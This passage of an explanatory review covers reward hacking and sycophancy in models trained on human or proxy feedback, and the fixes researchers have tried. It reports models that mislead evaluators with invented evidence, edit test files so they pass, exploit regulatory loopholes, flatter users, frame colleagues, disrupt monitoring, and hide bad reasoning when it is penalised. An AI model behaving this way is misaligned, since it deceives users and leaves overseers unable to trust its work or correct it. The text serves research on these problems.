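The evaluators had not become careless. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones, made more errors after the model was trained (between 71% and 90%, depending on the run).

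Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. The original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model's included convincing statistics. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code. Evaluators who could not follow it relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed them all. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

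Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code, but did little better than guessing on the model in this study. A detector that catches deception that was trained in deliberately may therefore miss misleading behaviour that results from a faulty reward.

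### A dispute about the training

Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard use of RLHF, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) disagreed after examining the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the reading task, the reward models scored arguments without access to the passage, an extreme case of partial observability. The policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage during training, and GPT-4o, asked to check these openings, judged that 86–88% lacked enough information to answer the questions. A policy that cannot find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter (A or B) about 98% of the time.

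They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had slipped from about 52% to 50%. In a further run, they kept the other changes but cut the passages again. The model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but does not fully explain the original reward hacking.

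Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that limited information was part of the design, since human evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna's team replied that the paper never mentioned these limits and that developers would normally treat them as serious bugs. This seems a fair criticism of the claim that ordinary RLHF produces an effect of this size. But Chandna's team did not repeat the human study, and they retrained only one of the three models. The programming result is probably sounder, because only about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. However, a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

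The measurements of people's errors are still valid. They show what can happen when a model is unlikely to be right and is rewarded for sounding right. Developers might create the same conditions without any bug by training a system on problems that it cannot yet solve and its evaluators cannot easily check.

### People like agreement, up to a point

Evaluators in those tasks were trying to find the correct answer, whereas people who rate a chatbot's reply to a personal question may only be saying whether they liked it. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that human preference data can favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful. Their main experiments used ordinary prompts, but Wen and colleagues point out that in the part with human judges, the model had been explicitly told to deceive.

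*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two experiments on how people react to flattery. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel described on Reddit, where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took the writer's side or did not. In the second, 800 people exchanged eight rounds of messages with a flattering or a more critical chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

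In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. On a seven-point scale, people who had been flattered also rated themselves more in the right, by 2.04 points in the first experiment and 1.04 points in the second. They were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45 and 0.49 points.

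These effects hardly changed when Cheng and colleagues accounted for personality, background and attitudes to AI. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to pick out the few users who rewarded harmful encouragement. A chatbot may not need to target users this way with mild flattery, because most people seem to reward it a little. In 2025, OpenAI had trouble with a sycophantic version of ChatGPT that it had trained using users' ratings.

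Quarrels have no answer that can be checked as correct, so these ratings cannot show that people prefer falsehoods. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured accuracy separately. They instructed versions of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first, flatter mildly or flatter strongly, and gave a fourth version no special instructions. They first tested each version on factual questions while a user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, the mild flatterer 44.7% and the strong flatterer 8.7%.

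Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions. Each discussion lasted up to seven exchanges. On average, people rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strong flatterer 4.47. For satisfaction, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 and the ordinary version 4.41. But the policy questions had no correct answers, so the experiment did not test whether people prefer false answers to true ones. The instructions also changed both the model's warmth and its readiness to agree, and Naveed and Fain could not tell which change people were responding to.

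Stronger flattery did not earn higher ratings than the ordinary version, and *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) describes a similar limit. Participants read replies about personal and work conflicts at five levels, from critical to extremely flattering. Quality ratings rose from critical replies to neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell as the flattery became stronger. Ratings like these would discourage gushing praise, but they would do much less to discourage a reply that accepts a mistaken assumption without comment, because the reader may not recognise it as flattery.

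### Would raters notice a false record?

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether 50 people recruited online would notice if the system recorded the opposite of their choice. They read pairs of AI answers, picked the better one from each pair and explained their choice on the next page. Four times, that page showed each person the answer they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice.

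Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had picked an answer explaining how the planet Venus became linked with Lucifer. The participant was then shown the other answer as if it were their choice, and defended it as "specific and accurate", although it claimed that Lucifer was a planet. Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps.

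The task made the swaps easy to miss. The second page showed only one answer, in unfamiliar text, so participants had to rely on memory. Some may also have noticed a swap and kept quiet. Afterwards, 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who could describe them but had not objected to any. If a rater does not object to a false label, it stays in the training data whether or not they noticed it.

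The finding matters for feedback tampering. If a fault or an attack reversed some of the stored judgements, the people who made them would probably miss many of the reversals, even if they could see the record. The finding does not show that 91% of preference labels are false, since the experimenter made these swaps on purpose.

Wu then measured the damage false labels do by swapping some labels in a public set of human preferences and training reward models on the result. Swapping about 16% of labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a small model, and swapping about 33% halved it in a larger one. But swapping 10% of labels lowered the model's accuracy at predicting preferences by only 0.9 points, which a routine check could easily miss. Swapping 30% of labels nearly destroyed the signal if they came from the closest comparisons, but left it largely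 intact if they came from the clearest ones.

Replacing people with AI judges introduces a different weakness. When Wu openly pressured 13 AI judges to change their choices, the median judge did so 91% of the time.

### Forecasting the gain from repeated ratings

Developers often collect only one judgement of each comparison. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) uses several people's ratings of each output to forecast how much optimisation will help before anyone runs it.

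They start with a collection of outputs, each of which has several human ratings and a proxy score. The proxy can be an AI judge's score, or one person's rating checked against the average of the others. They model optimisation as a gradual shift of weight towards outputs with high proxy scores. If d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weighting and the original one, the expected rise in human ratings is approximately

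gain = A√d + Bd

A is √2 times the covariance between the proxy and the human ratings, divided by the proxy's standard deviation, so it is large when the proxy tracks human ratings well. B corrects for how good the outputs at the extremes of the proxy scale are, and a negative B means the gains are starting to level off. The formula has the same form as the one Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling, although they used d for the square root of the divergence.

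Suppose A is 0.8 and B is −0.6. At a divergence of 0.1, A alone predicts a gain of 0.25, while the full formula predicts 0.19. A developer who knew only how well the proxy matched human ratings on average would overestimate the gain.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on existing ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They estimated A and B from 30% of the outputs and checked the forecast on the rest. This forecast was more accurate than forecasts that used only A, used only the consistency of the human ratings, or assumed no gain.

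However, the method cannot yet predict when optimisation will stop helping. In the example, the formula peaks at a divergence of about 0.44, but Choi and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to 0.10 and warn against using them to predict a later fall. A divergence of 0.10 is very gentle optimisation, since picking the better of two answers usually produces about 0.19. When the team trained a language model on preferences, the gain was about half of what the idealised shift in weight would have delivered, and another model, not people, measured that gain. The method could help a developer decide whether a small amount of optimisation is worthwhile, but it offers no protection against a policy that searches hard for errors.

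### Help from debating models

Researchers have tested debate with human judges more often than any other form of AI assistance. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier trials. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see, and debate then worked better than "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) also found that debate helped human judges when the debaters were language models and the text was hidden from the judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when no text was hidden, AI judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly.

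Hiding a text from the judge creates a clear but artificial gap in knowledge, since the judge could answer the question by reading the text. Carro and colleagues instead used a gap in expertise. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The judges were 507 people without expertise in these subjects, spread over five experiments. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read or took part in an exchange, and then chose again. In a debate, each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

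| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate and judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, with a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The adviser argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Judges could question the adviser, but they became more confident without becoming more accurate. An explanation from one source may therefore persuade people equally well whether it is right or wrong, which is relevant to the proposal that a system should explain its own work.

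Debate did better, though the advantage is modest. The percentages imply that only about 90 people judged debates on their own, so their final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. When Carro and colleagues also count people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, 61.3% of judges were right after the debate, which luck is unlikely to explain. Accuracy in the discussion groups went from 63.0% before discussion to 62.2% after, so talking it over did not help. Even the best voting method left about a third of the verdicts wrong on questions with two possible answers.

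Judges' confidence was somewhat useful for identifying which verdicts to trust. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judges were that confident. A developer could train on those verdicts alone, although this would discard most of the feedback and might reward a persuasive system for making judges feel certain.

AI judges responded less predictably to the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when the gap between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large. However, they did not vary the gap directly, and their human judges benefited even though they presumably faced a large gap.

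There is less evidence about AI critiques, in which a model points out possible faults and a person decides whether they are real. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that most research on AI assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. They named Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study of critiques as an exception.

Some newer studies have looked at AI feedback on people's own work. Naveed and Fain asked 198 people to draft two emails, get feedback from one of their four chatbots at least twice, and revise. People who used the accuracy-first chatbot added about 15 words on average, while those who used the mildly flattering one added 7, but an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The task may have been too easy for better criticism to matter. Naveed and Fain cite a 2026 study by Bo and colleagues, which found that sycophantic help on a harder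 technical problem could stop beginners from correcting their misconceptions.

### Paid raters and expert supervisors

Researchers can only score evaluators on questions whose answers someone already knows, so they create a gap between judge and system by limiting the judge's time, hiding information or recruiting people from outside the field. In Wen's reading task, three to five people with no time limit had established each correct answer. The evaluators who failed in three minutes might well have succeeded in an hour. An expert supervising a far more capable system could fail from lack of understanding rather than lack of time, and another hour might not help.

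In other ways, experts would be better placed. They could run their own checks, consult colleagues and wait to see what happened. They would also have more reason to care about the result than someone earning a few dollars per verdict. But experts may like being agreed with just as much as other people do. The finance director who pushed through the price rise knows a lot about accounts and still wants to hear that it worked.

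The evaluators in these experiments also faced systems far weaker than a highly capable AI would be. The models that misled Wen's evaluators had about 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Carro and colleagues told their debaters which side to argue but did not train them to win. A debater trained for months against the same few experts would have many chances to learn what those experts overlook. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average debates, not the worst ones a debater could produce.

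A more informative experiment would vary the evaluators' expertise. Researchers could have beginners, students and specialists judge the same questions, and train a separate system against each group. If the trained systems fooled beginners but not specialists, that would support relying on better evaluators. In a related experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges who were less confident before a debate gained about four points more from it than confident judges did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

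## Experiments that apply a fix and keep training

If the argument that patching does not converge is right, a system that keeps training after developers fix one exploit will find a similar one. Williams and colleagues saw this happen once, when their chatbot stopped inventing bookings and began talking users out of their trips. In more recent experiments, researchers repeat the test many times within one training run, patching each exploit that appears.

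### Penalties written during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated form of patching called Dynalize. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter language model on two tasks: replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. In each task, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the answers, and clinical psychologists provided the preferences for the counselling task. To track quality independently, the team used two benchmarks in which another AI model judges the work.

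Every five training steps, a second language model reads 32 recent answers, along with their scores and labels that show which answers training is about to reinforce. If it finds a bad habit that the reward model seems to like, it writes a penalty for that habit. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the list of penalties. The reward for answer y to prompt x at step t is

r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ Σ h_j(x, y)

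Here r_RM is the reward model's score, the sum runs over the penalties on the list at that step, and h_j is 1 if the answer shows habit j and 0 otherwise. Baldo and colleagues set λ to 0.5. Suppose one reply scores 1.6 but shows three of the listed habits, and a plainer reply scores 0.9 and shows none. The penalties lower the first reply's score to 0.1, so training favours the second. A penalty leaves the list once there is a step where no answer triggers it.

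| Training | Counselling quality (1 to 6), best and final | Story quality (0 to 100), best and final |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69, 3.37 | 58.9, 54.8 |
| Reward model with penalties | 3.92, 3.80 | 62.1, 60.5 |

When the team used the reward model alone, its score kept rising while the quality of the policy's work peaked and then fell, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. With penalties, the policy earned a lower score from the reward model but did better work. The model that wrote the penalties also judged both benchmarks, which could have biased the result, but two other judges found a similar or larger advantage when they rated the same counselling conversations.

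Continuous patching raised both peak and final quality, which suggests that patches do more than move a fault around. But quality still fell after its peak, by 0.12 points in counselling compared with 0.32 without penalties, and the runs lasted only 200 steps.

### Twenty bad habits

In the counselling task, the system wrote 20 penalties for habits such as asking several questions at once, offering the patient a menu of options, opening with filler like "Okay, so", and crediting patients with insights they have not expressed. Most of these habits would be harmless in a single reply but become a problem when they spread across many. When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end the average reply showed more than four of the 20 habits, compared with fewer than two when the penalties were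 added. In the writing task, almost every story from the policy trained without penalties contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, much as OpenAI's sentiment-trained model had settled on wedding parties.

In counselling, 11 penalties were added to the list in the first 100 steps and nine in the second 100, so additions showed little sign of slowing. In creative writing, additions fell from 11 to four over the same periods. Rare habits tended to disappear within a few steps of being penalised, but the most common ones persisted at low rates, so the list usually grew.

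Five of the 20 counselling penalties are also similar, since they all concern explanations that the patient did not ask for. The first, at step 25, covers scientific background to an activity. Later ones cover why an exercise works, mini-lectures on symptoms, and long explanations before a suggestion. Another model was supposed to reject any penalty that overlapped with an existing one. The habit may have kept returning in forms that the earlier wording didn't cover, as the idea of a nearest unblocked strategy predicts, or the checking model may have let some near-duplicates through. The list is consistent with both explanations.

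### Retraining the reward model on its own mistakes

Perhaps developers should correct the reward model itself instead of correcting its scores from outside. Baldo and colleagues could try this because they already had a list of exploits and thousands of answers that used them. They built about 15,000 new comparisons for the counselling task. In each, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and had a high score from the original reward model, while the rejected reply to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty. They added these to the roughly 30,000 examples that had trained the original reward model, so a third of the new training set targeted known exploits.

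They then trained a policy against the new reward model. Quality rose at first and then fell, while the reward model's score kept climbing. When they also switched on Dynalize, it wrote 15 penalties, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the first 20. Some cover familiar habits, such as asking several questions at once and restating the patient's words before a question, so retraining had not fully removed even the habits it targeted. One of the new penalties is for curt replies such as "Night." Many of the original penalties were for long-windedness, and the comparisons that discouraged it may have made the new reward model favour short replies too much.

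A routine check would not have revealed the problem, because the old and new reward models both predicted about 78.5% of the preferences in a test set correctly. The reasoning judges' accuracy on ordinary answers had not revealed a problem either.

The experiment covers one task and one round of retraining, so it cannot show whether a fifth or tenth round would have produced a reward model that was harder to exploit. But it does show that a developer who collects a good list of exploits, builds a large dataset against them and then freezes the retrained reward model should expect the policy to start exploiting it again. Baldo and colleagues also tried scoring up to four successive replies to a simulated patient, hoping that the reward model would detect tricks repeated within a conversation. The policy still hacked the reward, partly in the same ways.

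### A new rule for every loophole

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) patched loopholes with written rules instead of small penalties. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated settings in which a model earns points by making plans under a set of regulations. For 32 of the settings, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that authorities had later adopted or proposed to close loopholes. The model sees the regulations and how they award points, but isn't told to look for loopholes. Another language model simulates what each plan would lead to and scores it.

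Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a rule against it and adds the rule to the model's instructions. Any later plan that breaks the rule earns nothing. In the standard runs, the trained model's plans exploited 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments addressed. Without training, the same model exploited 43% when given the growing list of rules, so training added substantially to the effect of the rules.

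Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the settings.

| Setting | Loopholes found | Rules added | Round with the best score, counting from 0 | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
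| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The best scores mostly came early, but the number of loopholes kept rising. Later plans often scored poorly but kept the mechanism of an earlier exploit, reworded to fit the new rules more closely. Liu and colleagues saw this in the drug-patent and credit-card settings. They think many of the rules addressed the visible way a plan earned its points but not the underlying mechanism.

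The same figures offer some support for patching. In four of the five settings, no plan passed in the last round, so the rules had at least made it much harder for exploits to pass. But a plan can also fail because it is malformed, and a list of 58 rules might exclude sensible plans along with the exploits. A pass rate of zero could therefore mean either that the rules closed the loophole or that the model can no longer write an acceptable plan.

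Each setting deducts points for certain bad outcomes, and Liu and colleagues multiplied those deductions by factors from 0 to 20. Higher factors delayed the first successful exploit but hardly changed the share of historical loopholes that the model found, probably because a good loophole avoids the listed outcomes and so leaves no deduction to multiply. Bentham's rule has the same limit when the chance of detection is zero. The team also tried several standard ways of restraining training in three settings. The most effective, making the model's output less random, cut the average share of loopholes found from 70% to 57% by narrowing the search in general.

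A model trained on the real regulations was also good at finding loopholes in settings it had never seen. Its best version beat models trained directly on those settings by more than 15 percentage points. Repeated patching may therefore have had the unwelcome side effect of teaching it something more general than a collection of tricks.

The evaluator in all of these experiments was simulated. Human annotators accepted about 90% of the simulator's interpretations of what a plan involved, but its rules for what follows from an action are much simpler than real institutions. Liu and colleagues treat their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of real damage. A language model also wrote the rules, and a skilled lawyer might have written fewer and better ones.

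Patching seems to have worked better in counselling than in SocioHack, perhaps because the counselling reward model had learned from psychologists and still scored good replies higher after the penalties had removed the bad habits. SocioHack rewards outcomes such as money saved, and an honest plan may score lower than one that exploits a loophole.

### Fixes that draw on the truth

Some developers can check at least part of the work directly. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small task where this is easy and compares several fixes. A model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can either solve the problem or edit the files so that the test passes anyway. The training reward depends mainly on whether the test passes, while the researchers separately track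 correct answers.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat when reinforcement learning was their only training on the task. The researchers also tried training the models first on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model. They followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the test, and 1.2% of those solutions were cheats. After reinforcement learning, one model that had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone cheated on more than 96% of problems in the final evaluation. Some others, including one of similar size, did not learn to cheat.

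The team tried its fixes on the most susceptible model. Each brought cheating below 20%, but their effects on honest work differed greatly.

| Fix | What it did to honest success |
|---|---|
| A strict instruction not to tamper with the test | Fell to zero |
| A milder instruction | Settled near 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early in training, then partly recovered |
| A penalty for detected cheating | Recovered and kept improving |
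| Removing the cheats before the first stage of training | Reached about 78%, the best result |

In inoculation prompting, the least intuitive of these, the developer tells the model to exploit the loophole during training, then drops the instruction when the model goes into use. The developer hopes the model will learn to cheat only when asked. In this task, the method nearly eliminated cheating once the instruction was gone.

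The penalty worked even though cheating still scored higher than failing on problems the model could not solve. An honest solution scored 1 and a failure 0, while a cheat scored 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the size of the penalty. But this model could learn to solve most of the problems, and honest solutions then scored higher than cheats. The effect also carried over to other programming tasks. On one public benchmark, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty grew.

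Removing cheats from the training data requires someone to know the right answers, but only once and for a fixed set of solutions. The penalty can be applied without right answers, using a program that detects when the model has edited a file, because every cheat in this task involves such an edit. For a counsellor's reply or a ten-year forecast, no one knows the right answer, and cheating doesn't require an edit that a program could detect.

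New measurements taken during training can also keep a reward model accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to suggest better ways of training other models. Testing one suggestion can take 45 hours on an advanced chip, so they had a second model predict how well each suggestion would work, based on records of 100 past experiments, and used the predictions as the reward. At three points during training, they tested some of the suggestions that the second model rated highest and added the results to its records.

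In a longer run, they compared this with a predictor that kept its original 100 records. The original predictor correctly ranked 72% of pairs of suggestions at first. By step 128 it ranked only 37% correctly, which is worse than chance, because the policy had moved towards suggestions that the predictor overrated. The updated predictor still ranked 61% correctly. For example, the original predictor overrated a particular change for one family of models, and the policy trained on it went from proposing that change in 30% of its suggestions for that family to 79%. With updates, the share fell to 8% after the first round of real results.

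When the team tested randomly chosen suggestions instead of the highest-rated ones, the average real improvement fell by more than a third, from 17.1 to 10.8 thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of prediction error. Training is about to reinforce the highest-rated suggestions, so an error there does the most harm. A finance director with a limited audit budget might likewise audit the reports that the reward model rates highest, in addition to the random sample that Christiano's counterfactual oversight would provide. But Lin and colleagues could measure the true result by experiment, whereas an audit that the system can fool would add errors to the records instead of corrections.

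### Writing down what good work is

For tasks without a right answer, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. An AI judge checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share it meets. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model, but it can be exploited in its own ways. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost points on easier ones.

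Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two ways rubrics fail. The judge may tick a criterion that the answer does not meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important. They trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and checked the results with a three-member panel of more advanced models.

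On medical questions, the share of newly earned ticks that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. A better judge therefore removed most of this problem, but it did much less to stop answers from improving on the rubric while getting worse overall. The panel preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original on 86% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when it judged the answers as a whole. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and far more long-winded.

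This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only about 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues found this pattern by correlation and did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would help. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method of repairing rubrics before training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues plant known biases in a judge so that they can see when a policy starts to exploit them.

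### Making exploits pay less

A developer who does not know what the exploits are can still try to reduce the reward they earn. One approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by taking the lowest. An odd answer that gets 9 from one model and 3 from another then counts as a 3. This works only against errors that the models do not share. In 2024, Coste and colleagues reported that such ensembles help reduce over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they mitigate reward hacking without eliminating it.

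*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar effect without extra models by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening with a neat summary to look well organised, is then rewarded only some of the time. On a benchmark of research questions, quality under the full rubric peaked near step 200 without dropout and then fell by 21.5 points. Dropping about half of the criteria at each step reduced the fall to 16.4 points. The peaks were similar, and the final scores were about 46% without dropout and 53% with it.

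MONA, the design that pairs short-term rewards with an overseer's approval, goes further in changing the incentive. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive much later, so a policy can learn to prepare an exploit several steps ahead. MONA withholds that credit. If the accounts system delays its payments to suppliers in March, the healthier bank balance in May adds nothing to the reward for that decision. The decision is rewarded only if it looked good to the overseer when the system made it.

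In 2025, MONA's developers at Google DeepMind reported that it prevented multi-step exploits that models learned under ordinary training, even though the overseer could not recognise them as exploits. This is an advantage over patching, which can start only after somebody notices the fault. But MONA still rewards exploits that work in a single step, such as flattering the director. Agents trained with it, like approval-directed agents, also miss good long-term plans when the overseer does not see the value of the first steps.

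| What the developer needs | Fixes that depend on it | Where they stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the exploit | Penalties for named habits, written rules, a reward model retrained on known exploits, a detector of edited files, inoculation prompting | Exploits that nobody has noticed or described |
| Access to true value | Removing cheats from the training data, updating a reward model with measured results | Work that nobody can check reliably or in time |
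| A changed incentive | Ensembles, ignoring random criteria, MONA | Exploits that still pay, such as shared errors or single-step tricks |

The categories overlap a little. A stronger judge brings the reward closer to true value but doesn't make them equal. Dynalize detects exploits without users having to know them in advance, but it can penalise only those that are visible in the answers, and only after they have started to become more common.

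### Fixes that hold only where developers applied them

A fix can also work in one kind of situation but not in another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The models also misbehaved in unrelated ways, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Safety training on chat-style prompts made them behave well in chat-style tests, but they still misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions instead of just answering. A developer who ran only the chat-style tests would have missed the remaining misbehaviour.

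It is uncertain how often cheating spreads in this way. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the main experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. Most of their training runs produced cheating, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one of the worst cases, a small model framed a colleague in 65% of the trials that gave it the chance, but tried to disrupt monitoring in only 4% of another set of trials. The largest model changed little in most runs, and in one setting behaved better after training. The team also tried inoculation prompting, but agreed with a commenter that the low rates of misbehaviour and wide margins of error made those results hard to interpret.

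Developers who monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble face a related risk. Baker and colleagues found that penalising visible bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it and keep misbehaving, a finding that Khalifa and colleagues describe as deeply concerning. The patterns that Baldo and colleagues found in their counselling and writing models also appeared in the models' reasoning, although the reward model never scored it. In the writing task, the share of reasoning passages that named the online forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%. Training one part of a model's output can therefore change other parts that nobody meant to train.

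## What deployed systems have shown

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. This is probably the best-documented case of human approval going wrong in a widely used product. OpenAI published two accounts of it, and the New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about the episode and related harms.

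### The thumbs-up update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, which reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

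A new signal can change which reply wins without getting most of the weight. In an invented example, the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the user ratings have a tenth of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.77 to 0.63, but if they have four tenths, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the update's sycophancy. Its evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The company then tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used ChatGPT. These users liked the update and, according to *What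 OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), were more likely to come back every day. The trial was unlikely to expose the fault because it measured users' approval, which the update was too good at winning.

OpenAI says some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found the update too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI had to weigh the impressions of a few experts against favorable user data. It relied on the data, and later called this the wrong decision.

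The release was complete by Friday, 25 April, and users began complaining at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also found that the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was also sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding over earlier versions.

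Users liked the update in the trial but hated it in public. The people who complained were the most vocal users, who may not resemble the rest. People may also like a flattering reply when they rate it by itself but object once they see the same flattery everywhere. Similarly, the habits that Baldo and colleagues penalised in their counselling model were mostly harmless in a single reply.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to invite volunteers to try some updates early, and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also said the company would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it would still reward flattery that keeps them satisfied.

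How much of this was due to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is uncertain. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and how it drew on recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that each may have contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that investigated concluded more firmly that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

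Preference signals are not the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models. Undue validation of the user and reluctance to be direct both rose sharply during fine-tuning on example answers. A third kind, accepting the user's framing of a question, was already present in models that had only been trained to predict text.

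### Whether flattery fell

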